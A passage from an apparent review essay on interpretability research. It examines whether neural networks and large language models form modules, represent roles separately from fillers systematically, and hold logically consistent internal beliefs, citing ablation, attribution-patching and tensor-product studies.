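| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Blue circle | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Changing the colour moves the activations along (1, 0), and changing the shape moves them along (1, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart, so a rotation, which preserves angles, can't align them with two perpendicular axes. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 gives a coordinate that changes only with colour, while unit 2 changes only with shape. This map stretches some directions up to about 2.6 times as much as others. Saha and colleagues capped this ratio, called the condition number, so that a map couldn't succeed just by hugely magnifying tiny differences.

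They tested the levels on recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step. For each pair of tasks, they trained a map so that one block of coordinates contained enough information for the first task and another block enough for the second. The remaining coordinates formed a residual. They then ran the network on new trials, zeroed one block at every time step and measured accuracy on both tasks. Their score is

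max(min(*d*₁, *d*₂) − max(*c*₁, *c*₂), 0)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the accuracy losses on the intended tasks and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the losses on the tasks that should have been spared.

In one experiment, networks received noisy motion and colour signals and a cue indicating which to report. Before ablation they were right on 87% of trials. Zeroing the motion block lowered accuracy on motion by 36.4 percentage points and on colour by 3.6. Zeroing the colour block lowered accuracy on colour by 31.4 points and on motion by 2.6. The score is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing gives 50% on this task, so reducing each ability to chance without harming the other would score only about 0.37. Separating neurons or rotating the space gave scores close to zero.

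The main experiment used networks with 256 units that had learned 11 tasks. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues had found that such networks have groups of specialised units if they use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, but not if they use the S-shaped function tanh. Saha and colleagues compared two unrelated tasks, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger:

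| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A more thorough search for separate neurons in the tanh network raised its score only to 0.08, but the network is still clearly modular at the looser levels. In the softplus network, the linear map scored slightly lower than the rotation. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the search for a linear map doesn't always find the best one.

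The results for image and language models are weaker evidence. Saha and colleagues combined 100 scenes with 100 artistic styles and trained maps to separate content from style. In the image model Swin-Base, an image's nearest neighbours were 16 times as likely to share its style in the style block as in the content block. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. A rotation gave ratios of 7.2 for style and 2.6 for content, while dividing up the neurons gave about 1.1 and 1.0, which is almost no separation. Most other image models behaved similarly, but the ResNets showed little separation at any level.

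For language models, the researchers separated grammatical structure from meaning by using paraphrases and sentences with the same structure but different words. In GPT-2 XL, a linear map separated the two strongly, but dividing up the neurons did not separate them. The paper's abstract describes the image and language results as dissociations under ablation, but the experiments compare nearest neighbours and don't measure how the models behave after a block is removed. They show that the information can be separated, but not yet that the models process it separately.

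### Whether a flexible map would find modules anywhere

A linear map in a 256-dimensional space has 65,536 adjustable numbers, which might be enough to create an apparent separation. In the motion and colour experiment, Saha and colleagues replaced each trained map with random ones that stretched the space by the same amounts. The average score fell from 0.26 to 0.001. Maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01.

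These controls show that flexibility alone isn't enough, but they are rather easy to pass, because the random maps had no training and shuffled answers leave nothing to learn. A better control used real tasks that share a computation. One task was to compare two stimuli, and another added a delay between them. Even with the most favourable settings, the score was at most 0.05 in the softplus network and 0 in the tanh network. The method also correctly failed to separate the content of a digit image from the digit's category, because the content determines the category.

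So the method doesn't find modules everywhere, but it may still find separate information where the machinery is shared. Motion and colour enter the network as separate inputs, so zeroing the motion block could cut off the motion input before it reaches a shared decision process. Ablating the residual lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, which fits this interpretation. A useful further control would be to train a network with a deliberately shared decision stage and check whether the map still shows two modules.

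In the same networks, a regression found one direction for motion and another for colour, each accounting for over 75% of the variance in its signal. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the information in that direction was present but not needed. The trained maps needed blocks of about 15 dimensions to produce the full dissociation, so ablating only one direction could make a modular network look as if it didn't use the information at all.

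### Four kinds of task in large language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found separation between individual neurons. It tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which depend on different networks in the human brain.

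Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and "The key on the table", which calls for "is". For each neuron, Han and colleagues calculated

(*z*_original − *z*_alternative) × ∂*M*/∂*z*

where *z* is the neuron's activation and *M* measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. The first factor is large if the neuron distinguishes the two prompts, and the second is large if the neuron affects the answer. The product estimates what would happen if one swapped the neuron's activation for its value on the other prompt. This method, attribution patching, scores every neuron at once without a separate experiment for each.

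They then compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured overlap as the number of neurons on both tasks' lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, so two tasks from one domain shared roughly 23% of their top neurons, and two from different domains roughly 6%. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone nearly recovered the four domains.

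The ablation experiment gave misleading activations to the top neurons for one task while the model did another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points if the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points if they didn't. Language was the most separate domain, since disrupting its neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points on tasks in other domains. For social reasoning, the drops were 7.9 and 2.0 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

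The misleading activations came from the other prompt in each pair, so they pushed the model towards the wrong answer, which is a harsher intervention than brain damage. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also replaced activations with their average. With this milder intervention, losses within domains were 8.0 points instead of 32.9 for formal reasoning, and 1.8 instead of 14.9 for physical reasoning. Losses across domains averaged below one point, so the separation between domains remained. But the model mostly worked without these neurons, and the headline figure of 25.9 points overstates how much it depends on them.

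### The top 0.1% and the rest

The sharpness of the division depends on how many neurons one counts. Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis in all six models and the ablations in Qwen2.5-32B with different cutoffs:

| Neurons per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss within domains (points) | Loss across domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
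| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Some of the narrowing is unavoidable, since larger lists overlap more by chance. But two random lists of 5% of the neurons would have an overlap of only about 2.6%, well below the 10.2% across domains. The larger lists also matter more to performance, since ablating 5% of the neurons does more than twice as much damage as ablating 0.1%. Han and colleagues conclude that specialisation is concentrated in the most important neurons. This seems right, but it also means that tasks share much of the machinery they depend on. Even at 0.1%, the overlap across domains is about 60 times what random lists would give. These models seem to combine specialised neurons with shared ones, which leaves them some way short of having fully separate modules.

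### Shared words and shared answers

Tasks in one domain also use similar words. Physical reasoning tasks mention objects and materials, and social ones mention people and feelings. So Han and colleagues checked whether prompt similarity could produce the same groups. They scored each grouping against the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. Neuron overlap scored 0.78, and the best measure of the prompts' meaning scored 0.39. Tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than prompt similarity predicted, but the difference was much smaller when they controlled for that best measure than when they controlled for the other measures.

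The same analysis of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, found little beyond a division between language and everything else. This model did well on the language tasks but failed the rest, usually ranking the same answer higher for both prompts in a pair. The lack of a finer division in GPT-2 suggests that similar words alone don't produce one. But GPT-2 differs from the other models in size and training as well as ability, and the method may have little to detect when the difference between the prompts doesn't affect a model's answer.

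None of these controls fully accounts for differences in the answers that the tasks require. Han and colleagues measured the neurons' effects at the last token before the answer, so neurons that help produce numbers could appear on the list for every arithmetic task, whatever the calculation. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share a prompt template. It would help to write physical and social questions in one format, with the same two possible answers, and see whether their neurons still form separate groups.

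### Interference between tasks

Han and colleagues argue that modules protect tasks from each other. If two tasks use the same weights, learning one can disrupt the other. A gradient step for task A changes the loss on task B by about

−η **g**_A · **g**_B

where **g**_A and **g**_B are the gradients of the two losses and η is the step size. If the tasks depend on different weights, the dot product is zero and B is unaffected. If they share weights and the dot product is negative, the loss on B rises. But a positive dot product means that learning A also helps B, so interference gives no reason to separate tasks that benefit from the same changes. This might explain the combination of specialised and shared neurons. Han and colleagues studied only finished models, so they couldn't test it.

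Brains may have specialised regions partly because activating fewer neurons saves energy. Nothing in the training of these language models penalises active neurons, so if the models really have modules, saving energy can't be the only reason that modules form.

### Overlap before learning

To study the beginning of training, Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained a 410-million-parameter language model twice and applied attribution patching at every step. They focused on two tasks in which words such as "this" and "those" must agree with the following noun, one with regular nouns and one with irregular nouns. Before training, the two tasks shared 15% of their top 1% of neurons, while each shared about 3% with a similar task that had an adjective before the noun.

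The overlap then rose in jumps. In the second run it stayed near 14% until step 18, when it rose by 7 percentage points in a single step. At step 80 it jumped another 15 points, to more than half. The first run followed a similar pattern at slightly different times. Individual neurons kept joining and leaving the shared group, and only 165 formed a stable core between the two jumps. Overlap grew in the language tasks, where the loss was falling. In physical reasoning, which the model wasn't learning, it stayed near the baseline apart from a brief burst.

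Li and Li conclude that avoiding interference can't be the origin of the division because the division exists before learning, but this goes too far. An untrained network can't do either task, so ablation can't impair either ability or reveal a double dissociation. The two prompts are also almost the same apart from the noun, and similar inputs tend to activate similar neurons even with random weights. The early overlap is better evidence that attribution patching can find a pattern where there are no functional modules.

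The results bear on the idea that modules are accidents of early training. Both runs began with almost the same amount of overlap and went through almost the same sequence of jumps. Chance seems to affect the timing and which neurons end up in the group more than whether a group forms. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on two runs of one model and a few closely related tasks. Signs of conflict between the tasks' gradients were clear in the first run but weaker in the second, so interference remains a possible cause of the later changes.

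### Sparsity and competition

Researchers can also make modules more or less likely and see what else changes. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained small networks on five calculations with binary numbers: *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). They added a penalty on the size of the weights. A penalty proportional to |*w*| pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, so it can eliminate weights that contribute little, whereas a penalty proportional to *w*² pulls less as a weight shrinks, so it tends to leave many small weights.

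The |*w*| penalty made weights more specialised, especially in the last hidden layer. In that layer, a score measuring how much each weight's influence was concentrated on one calculation rose from 0.28 without the penalty to 0.88 with a fairly strong one. The first layer changed much less, and its weights still contributed to several calculations. The *w*² penalty produced larger and less specialised groups of weights.

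Shi and colleagues also kept only the weights that mattered for one calculation and deleted the rest. The network could still do that calculation but did worse on the others. The method partly guarantees this result, because each calculation has its own output units and the procedure deletes the output weights that the other calculations need. In a more interesting test, the researchers fed the result of the piece extracted for addition into the piece extracted for multiplication to calculate *a*(*a* + *b*), without further training. With stronger penalties, the combined pieces were at least as accurate as the original network. Pieces from networks trained without the penalty could also be combined, but they were much larger.

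Rossigneux and Haroun used competition instead of a penalty on weights. They divided a layer of an image classifier into four groups of neurons and let only the most active group process each image. The loss rewarded a clear choice of group for each image and equal use of the groups overall. Although training included no information about which classes were related, the network sent classes of the same broad kind, such as dogs or vehicles, to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. It classified 57.8% of images correctly, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network.

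Rossigneux and Haroun then ablated each group and compared the damage to the classes that mainly used it with the damage to other classes. In one layer the difference was 11.0 percentage points, barely more than the 10.6 points in the ordinary network. In the next layer it was 18.2 points, against 6.8 in the ordinary network. In the first of these layers, the choice of group had become about 18 times as informative about an image's class, so selectivity had again increased with almost no gain in modularity.

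Whether a network needs modules probably depends on its capacity. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) describes modularity as a response to limits on resources and information flow. If a representation has enough dimensions, a simple readout may solve even complex tasks without separate modules. This could help explain why networks with similar abilities have such different internal divisions, though none of these experiments varies the number of dimensions, the penalties and the conflict between tasks together.

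### Cause, result or separate matter

Abstraction doesn't require separate neurons. In the example where unit 1 holds colour plus shape, changing a circle to a square moves the activations by (2, 2) whatever the colour, so the abstraction score for shape is exactly 1. The score for colour is also 1. But the two units don't show a double dissociation, because zeroing unit 1 removes colour and leaves shape intact, while zeroing unit 2 removes shape and also disturbs colour, which depends on the difference between the units. More generally, rotating a representation never changes its abstraction scores, but it can turn neurons that each encode one feature into neurons that encode a mixture.

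Separate neurons are not sufficient for abstraction either. The lookup table uses a different unit for each picture, so one can remove its response to either red squares or blue circles without affecting the other. It is perfectly modular for recognising individual pictures but has no shared direction for shape. Modularity at the level of neurons is therefore best treated as separate from abstraction, and it depends on factors such as the activation function and penalties on weights.

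Separation after a linear map is much closer to abstraction. If the step between shapes is the same for red and blue pictures, and isn't parallel to the step between colours, then some linear map will give shape and colour their own coordinates. In this simple case the separation follows from the abstraction, so it can't have caused the abstraction. Saha and colleagues' content block also places images of the same scene together whatever their style, which is abstraction in the sense of invariance. Only ablation can determine whether the network computes with the two parts separately.

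Modules might still help networks build new abstractions from old ones. The reusable addition and multiplication pieces make this plausible, but Shi and colleagues chose how to connect them, and the original network had already learned the combined calculation. One could test the idea by training networks on the simple calculations with different sparsity penalties and then having them learn a new combination. If the more modular networks needed fewer examples, and scrambling their modules removed the advantage, modularity would help explain how higher-level abstractions form.

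## Systematic combination: whether structure is stored apart from content

Anyone who understands "dog bites man" also understands "man bites dog". The two sentences have the same content and differ only in structure, meaning which noun is the subject and which is the object. Understanding both is an example of systematicity: a system that can handle one combination of elements can also handle its recombinations. A network might achieve this by storing structure apart from content, with a state for "subject" that works the same way for "dog", "man" and any other noun. Such a state would be an abstraction, since it stands for what different subjects share.

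### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, used systematicity to argue against neural networks as a theory of the mind. Their argument has three premises:

1. Thought is systematic.
2. Systematicity requires representations with parts that can recombine, so that the same "dog" occurs in both thoughts.
3. Neural networks lack such parts, unless they implement a symbol system in the way that a computer's circuits implement a program.

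*Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma. If networks can't explain systematicity, they are an inadequate theory of the mind, but if they explain it by implementing a "language of thought", they aren't an alternative to a language of thought.

The first premise is roughly true. A person who understood "dog bites man" but not "man bites dog" would be very strange. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, describe a common reply, that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed. For instance, people's knowledge of the world interferes with their judgements of whether an argument is logically valid. But people are still systematic enough that their systematicity needs explaining.

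The second premise is too strong, because a lookup table could also handle both sentences. Using parts takes far less storage, since the table would need 100 million entries for 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs. But using parts doesn't guarantee systematicity. A symbolic program could have a rule for sentences with "dog" as the subject and none for "man". Symbolic models are systematic because their designers give them general rules, which doesn't explain why a learner would acquire such rules.

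Critics mostly attacked the third premise. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that researchers had already tried many times to build structured representations into networks, so structure couldn't be the main point of disagreement. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) listed several models offered as answers to the challenge and judged that it was generally unclear whether they succeeded.

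The charge of "mere implementation" matters less for learned systems than for psychology. If a network learned to implement a symbol system that nobody had built into it, that would be an important fact about how it forms abstractions.

### Binding words to roles

One of the models on that list was Paul Smolensky's tensor product representation, from 1990. If a network represents a sentence by adding up the vectors for its words, the total is the same whatever order the words are in. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a sentence about cats chasing dogs, which would get the same vector as one about dogs chasing cats. Smolensky solved this by giving each role a vector too, binding each word (the filler) to its role by multiplication, and then adding the results.

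In an invented example, let dog be (2, 1) and man (1, 3), and let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). The outer product of a filler and a role is a table of every number in the filler times every number in the role. For dog as subject, the rows are (2 × 1, 2 × 1) and (1 × 1, 1 × 1). The verb adds the same thing to both sentences, so the example leaves it out. With a slash between the rows of each table, the calculation is:

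| | "Dog bites man" | "Man bites dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | dog: 2, 2 / 1, 1 | man: 1, 1 / 3, 3 |
| Object | man: 1, −1 / 3, −3 | dog: 2, −2 / 1, −1 |
| Sum | 3, 1 / 4, −2 | 3, −1 / 4, 2 |

The first column of both sums is (3, 4), which is dog plus man and does not depend on their order. The second column encodes the structure, because it is dog minus man in one sentence and man minus dog in the other.

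We can find the subject of "dog bites man" by taking the dot product of each row with the subject vector (1, 1) and dividing by that vector's squared length, which is 2. The rows give (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, so the subject is (2, 1), or dog. Using the object vector instead gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (4 + 2)/2 = 3, so the object is (1, 3), or man. The same two calculations on the other sentence return man as the subject and dog as the object.

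The readout is exact here because the two role vectors are at right angles. Role vectors at other angles need different readout vectors, but an exact readout is still possible as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. In two dimensions, at most two role vectors can meet this condition. If the verb had a third role vector at (1, 0), this method would return "dog" plus half of "bites" as the subject.

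This code also shows that systematicity and a high abstraction score are different things. Replacing dog with man as the subject changes the sum by the same vector whatever the object is, so the score across different objects is 1. Making the same replacement in the object changes the sum at right angles to the first change, so the score across roles is 0. A probe trained to distinguish dogs from men as subjects would not work for objects, even though the network uses the same word vectors for both.

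### Fitting the code to trained networks

Smolensky described how one could design a network. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested whether ordinary networks learn something similar. They trained recurrent networks to compress up to six digits into one vector and then reproduce the digits from it. They then fitted a tensor product formula, ending in a linear map, to the vectors and fed its output to the half of the network that reproduces the digits.

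With roles that count a digit's position from both ends, the standard network still reproduced over 99% of the sequences. It reproduced 87% with positions counted from the left and 11% with positions counted from the right. Results were much weaker for four models trained on real sentences, where a formula that gave every word the same role, and so ignored order, did almost as well as the structured formulas.

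The 2026 study by McCoy and colleagues suggests that the structure a network stores depends on its task. Four kinds of network learned to copy, reverse or interleave letters, and roles based on each letter's position counted from both ends gave an average accuracy of at least 97% in all 12 combinations of network and task. When the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, which makes their original order irrelevant, a formula without order worked well. A scheme that defined a letter's role by its neighbours had 729 roles but did worse than the both-ends scheme, which had 21, so the number of adjustable parameters doesn't explain these results.

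The researchers then tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks involving arithmetic, logic, short Python programs and sentence rewriting. In every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the variable parts of the input with vectors computed by a formula. Average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

They also made 31 kinds of edit by subtracting one role-filler pair and adding another, and the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. For −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 inside the model should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked in 97.8% of cases. In a task about verb tenses, moving "polite" from the object to the subject turned "the economists stopped the polite tourists" into a sentence about polite economists. Moving adjectives like this worked in 98% of cases.

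Editing only a word's own vectors was usually enough to replace the word, but was much less effective for moving it to a different role. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store structure apart from content in a fairly literal sense, with a word's identity mostly in one place and information about structure spread over many tokens.

A formula like this could still succeed without being systematic, by learning a separate, unrelated vector for every pair, such as "dog as subject". To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues fitted it without certain pairs, such as C in third place, and tested it on inputs that contained them. If three pairs are new and the code has no systematic way of combining letters with positions, the three leftover letters can only be assigned to the three gaps by guessing, which is right one time in six. The formula did clearly better than such guessing in almost every case, although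 not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic. This is the best evidence that the networks' representations combine roles and fillers systematically.

The GPT-OSS results show that the model can produce answers from representations organised by role, but not how it works out the roles. The most accurate formula took its roles from a parser that the researchers had written for each task, which supplied labels such as "adjective modifying the object", so the formula started with the input already analysed.

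### Variables in a language model

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) traced that kind of processing for one simple task in Llama 3 70B. Each prompt had two complete groups of three random words and a third group missing its last word, all following the same pattern, either ABA or ABB. For example, after "cup key cup" and "sun map sun", the correct word to complete "pen hat" is "pen". The model was right 95% of the time, although it couldn't rely on associations between particular words.

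The proposed mechanism uses attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. It has three stages:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" match the third word of a group with an earlier word and pass on the position of the match. The second "cup" matches the first word, which marks it as an A.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the marks from the complete groups to predict that the next word will also be an A.
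3. In late layers, "retrieval heads" find the word that is A in the incomplete group and output it.

To test this, Yang and colleagues copied the output of individual heads from one prompt to another. For example, one prompt might contain "cup key cup" (ABA) and end in "pen hat", while the other contains "key cup cup" (ABB) and ends in "hat pen". The right answer is "pen" in both, but the final "cup" is an A in the first prompt and a B in the second. If a head carries the variable, copying its output from the ABB prompt to the ABA prompt should push the answer towards "hat", which is wrong for both originals. Copying the output of a head that carried only the finished answer would not have this effect, because that answer is "pen" in both prompts.

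A fairly small set of heads had the predicted effects, at the predicted positions and in the predicted order of layers. Ablating the highest-scoring heads of any of the three types quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers ablated the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads to get the same effect.

The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from ordinary induction heads, and the scores for the two types had a correlation of only 0.13. Symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the scores for heads that produce function vectors, so a function vector may sometimes be a prediction about an abstract variable.

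The variables were not perfectly abstract, since the heads' outputs also contained traces of the particular words. The patching and ablation experiments used only 20 prompts each, and the task has just two rules. Still, the evidence that Llama uses something like variables for this task is strong, because the patching, the ablations and the attention patterns all fit the same account.

### When the variables form

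Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a similar task and varied the training data to find out why such variables form (*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*). They averaged the activity at the third word over many ABA prompts, did the same for ABB prompts, and added the difference to the network's activity on new prompts. The flip rate is how often this switched the answer to the one the other rule would give. The same difference vector has to work for all words, so the test resembles a causal version of the abstraction score.

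| What varied | Less diverse data | Flip rate | More diverse data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 100 words | 5% | 500 words | near 100% |
| Rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Words tied to one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The networks with only 200 examples failed to generalise. Those with 100 words and two rules generalised to new prompts, apparently without a shared variable, and developed one only after much more training. When each word had appeared in only one role, networks with small vocabularies also failed once the roles were reversed, but those with larger vocabularies passed.

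The architecture mattered much less. A plain network with no attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it learned more slowly than a transformer.

The results show that sufficiently varied data cause a network to separate a role from the words that fill it, because it can no longer rely on the words alone. This answers part of the question Fodor and Pylyshyn left open, since no one designed these networks to have general rules.

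A low flip rate doesn't prove that a network has no variable, since the network might encode the role differently for different words. The small transformers also reproduced only the first of Llama's three stages. After that stage, they applied the rule by rotating the representations of the two candidate words.

### Several ways to find a partner

The results are less tidy for longer lists. Suppose a prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, then asks what Tim loves. A model could find the answer by position (the fourth pair), by name (whatever goes with Tim), or by a direct pointer to "tea" that it set up earlier. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) separated these methods by copying in activity from a second prompt, which listed Ann second and asked about her, and where the answer was "pie". With that activity copied in, the model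 should answer the original prompt with "jam" if it uses position, "ale" if it uses the name, and "pie" if it uses the pointer.

Language models turned out to use all three mechanisms. In lists of 20 groups, position was decisive near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of a small Gemma model, and the other two mechanisms compensated. The same pattern appeared in nine models, and a formula combining the three mechanisms agreed 95% with a model's predicted probabilities for the next word.

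The pointer exists because attention only runs backwards through a text, so in "Tim loves tea" the model can't copy "tea" back to "Tim" in case someone later asks who loves tea. The finding is good evidence for the mixed view because it identifies several partial mechanisms for one job and predicts when each will matter. The model changes its method in the middle of a list, which a general variable-binding system wouldn't need to do.

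### New combinations in behaviour

In 2018 Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN, a test in which networks translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. Recurrent networks did well on randomly chosen new commands. But when "jump" appeared only on its own in the training data, they almost always failed at "jump twice", even though they had learned "walk twice" and "run twice". Similarly, Kim and Linzen found in 2020 that when "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject in training, networks often made errors on sentences where it was an object.

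These failures are puzzling if networks represent roles and fillers systematically. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may do so only for combinations in their training data. In word2vec, for example, the vector for "queen" may fit the parallel with "king", "man" and "woman", but each word has its own entry in a table. If the training text had never contained "queen", that entry would be meaningless. Their test on unfamiliar pairs doesn't contradict this, because they withheld the pairs only from the formula, not from the networks.

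To locate the failure, one could use the formula to build the vectors for "hedgehog" as an object and insert them into a network trained on the word only as a subject. If the network then answered correctly, it could already use the new combination and had failed only to build it.

Training can also teach the skill directly. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer on 100,000 invented grammars. For example, if "dax" means a green circle, "dax fep" three green circles and "zup" a red circle, then "zup fep" should mean three red circles. Because the meanings changed from one grammar to the next, memorising them didn't help, and the network learned to work them out from the examples. It became about as systematic as people on this kind of task.

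Mondorf and colleagues extended the method to shapes on a grid. An object's shape, its colour and the presence of a neighbouring object each determined a transformation, such as a rotation. The examples showed single transformations and pairs, and the test required all three at once. A network with 5.7 million parameters, trained on about 83,000 such puzzles, got 78% right. Three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, scored between 0.5% and 2.7%.

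The gap reflects training more than what each kind of network can do. A language model with 8 billion parameters, already specialised in grid puzzles, went from 0.7% to 78% after further training on the examples within the test puzzles. The small network was also only partly systematic. Its average over several versions of the test fell from 87% to 21% when the examples no longer included pairs of steps, so it was much better at adding one step to a familiar combination than at building a combination from single steps.

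Evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested open-source models on multiple-choice questions that require making a complete list of items and then performing several operations on it. The models scored between 16% and 44%, but they were also bad at producing the lists, so missing knowledge could account for many of the errors. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) states that even leading language models can't generalise to new combinations, but the studies it cites in support were published between 2018 and 2023.

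None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026, and failures are generally becoming less common. Griffiths and colleagues judged in 2025 that the gap between networks and people was smaller than ever, citing models that could write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. They also noted that changes in capitalisation or spelling could still alter a model's behaviour unexpectedly.

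### Description or computation

A network's activity could fit a symbolic formula without the network computing with symbols, just as a planet follows an ellipse without calculating one. The fit is still informative, because most codes would fail it. For example, if roles are positions counted from the left, the vector for QMZ minus the vector for QS plus the vector for VS must equal the vector for VMZ.

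Successful edits are stronger evidence, because they show that the network's output depends on the parts the formula identifies. But they don't show which operation binds those parts. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major schemes for encoding symbols in vectors are special cases of their formula, and they don't claim that the networks calculate outer products.

They argue that networks approximate symbol systems without quite being them. Part of their evidence comes from a language model's vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence, which contains much of the information in that sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from these vectors. It got 71% right with vectors from a middle layer of GPT-OSS and 96% with the formula's versions of those vectors. The formula plausibly removed noise from a symbolic code, but it takes the sentence itself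 as input, so it could also be restoring details that the model had lost.

Griffiths and colleagues prefer to say that symbols describe the problem a network has to solve, while its activity describes how the network solves it. That may be enough to explain good behaviour on symbolic tasks, but not why editing GPT-OSS's internal state one role at a time usually produced the answer a symbol system would give.

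Even so, a model can represent symbolic structure without following symbolic rules, which would require it to apply the same operation to a role whatever fills it. The attention heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama come closest to this, but only approximately, and in a task with three-word sequences and two rules.

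## Logical consistency: whether represented truths obey negation and inference

A system that can recombine its concepts can still contradict itself. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected a mind's inferences to be as systematic as its thoughts, but language models can fail at even very short inferences. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a failure of negation with Llama 2 70B, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism. It illustrates a failure of transitivity with Macaw, a question-answering model that answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but no to "Does a magpie have wings?"

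Both are inconsistencies between answers. A model's internal representations could still be consistent, because later layers might distort them on the way to the output. Consistency is also different from accuracy. Someone who thinks that Paris is in Italy and not in France is consistent but wrong. Perfectly accurate answers have to be consistent, since truths never contradict each other, but mostly accurate answers can be inconsistent. A model that ignored the word "not" could score 90% on a test where one question in ten contains a negation, yet it would contradict itself on every statement paired with its negation.

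### Consistency in numbers

If a model attaches a probability P to each statement, consistency requires that

P(not A) = 1 − P(A)

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "the bridge is safe" and 0.8 to "the bridge is not safe". These should add up to 1, but their sum is 1.7. Someone who used them as prices would pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the bridge is safe, and 80 cents for one that pays a dollar if it isn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer loses 70 cents either way. If the 0.8 belonged to a different statement, such as "the road is open", there would be no contradiction, but the probability that the bridge is safe and the road is open would have to be between 0.7 and 0.8.

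Li, He and Li (2026) tested the negation condition in *Beyond Calibration* using 160 short texts, each with exactly one correct label out of three. They asked each model whether a given label was right and, separately, whether it was not. The two probabilities should sum to 1. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the sum was off by 0.064 on average. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, it was off by 0.293 when the researchers used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token, and by 0.122 when the model wrote its probabilities as numbers. With the first method, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Both Qwen figures came from the same weights, so the amount of inconsistency depends partly on how the probability is obtained.

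### Four standards for something like a belief

What would an internal state have to do to count as a belief about what is true? Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four standards, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. **Accuracy.** What researchers read from the state is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
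2. **Coherence.** The state roughly obeys logic, covers sentences built with "not", "and" and "or", and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence.
3. **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
4. **Use.** The model's output depends on the state in the way it should depend on a belief.

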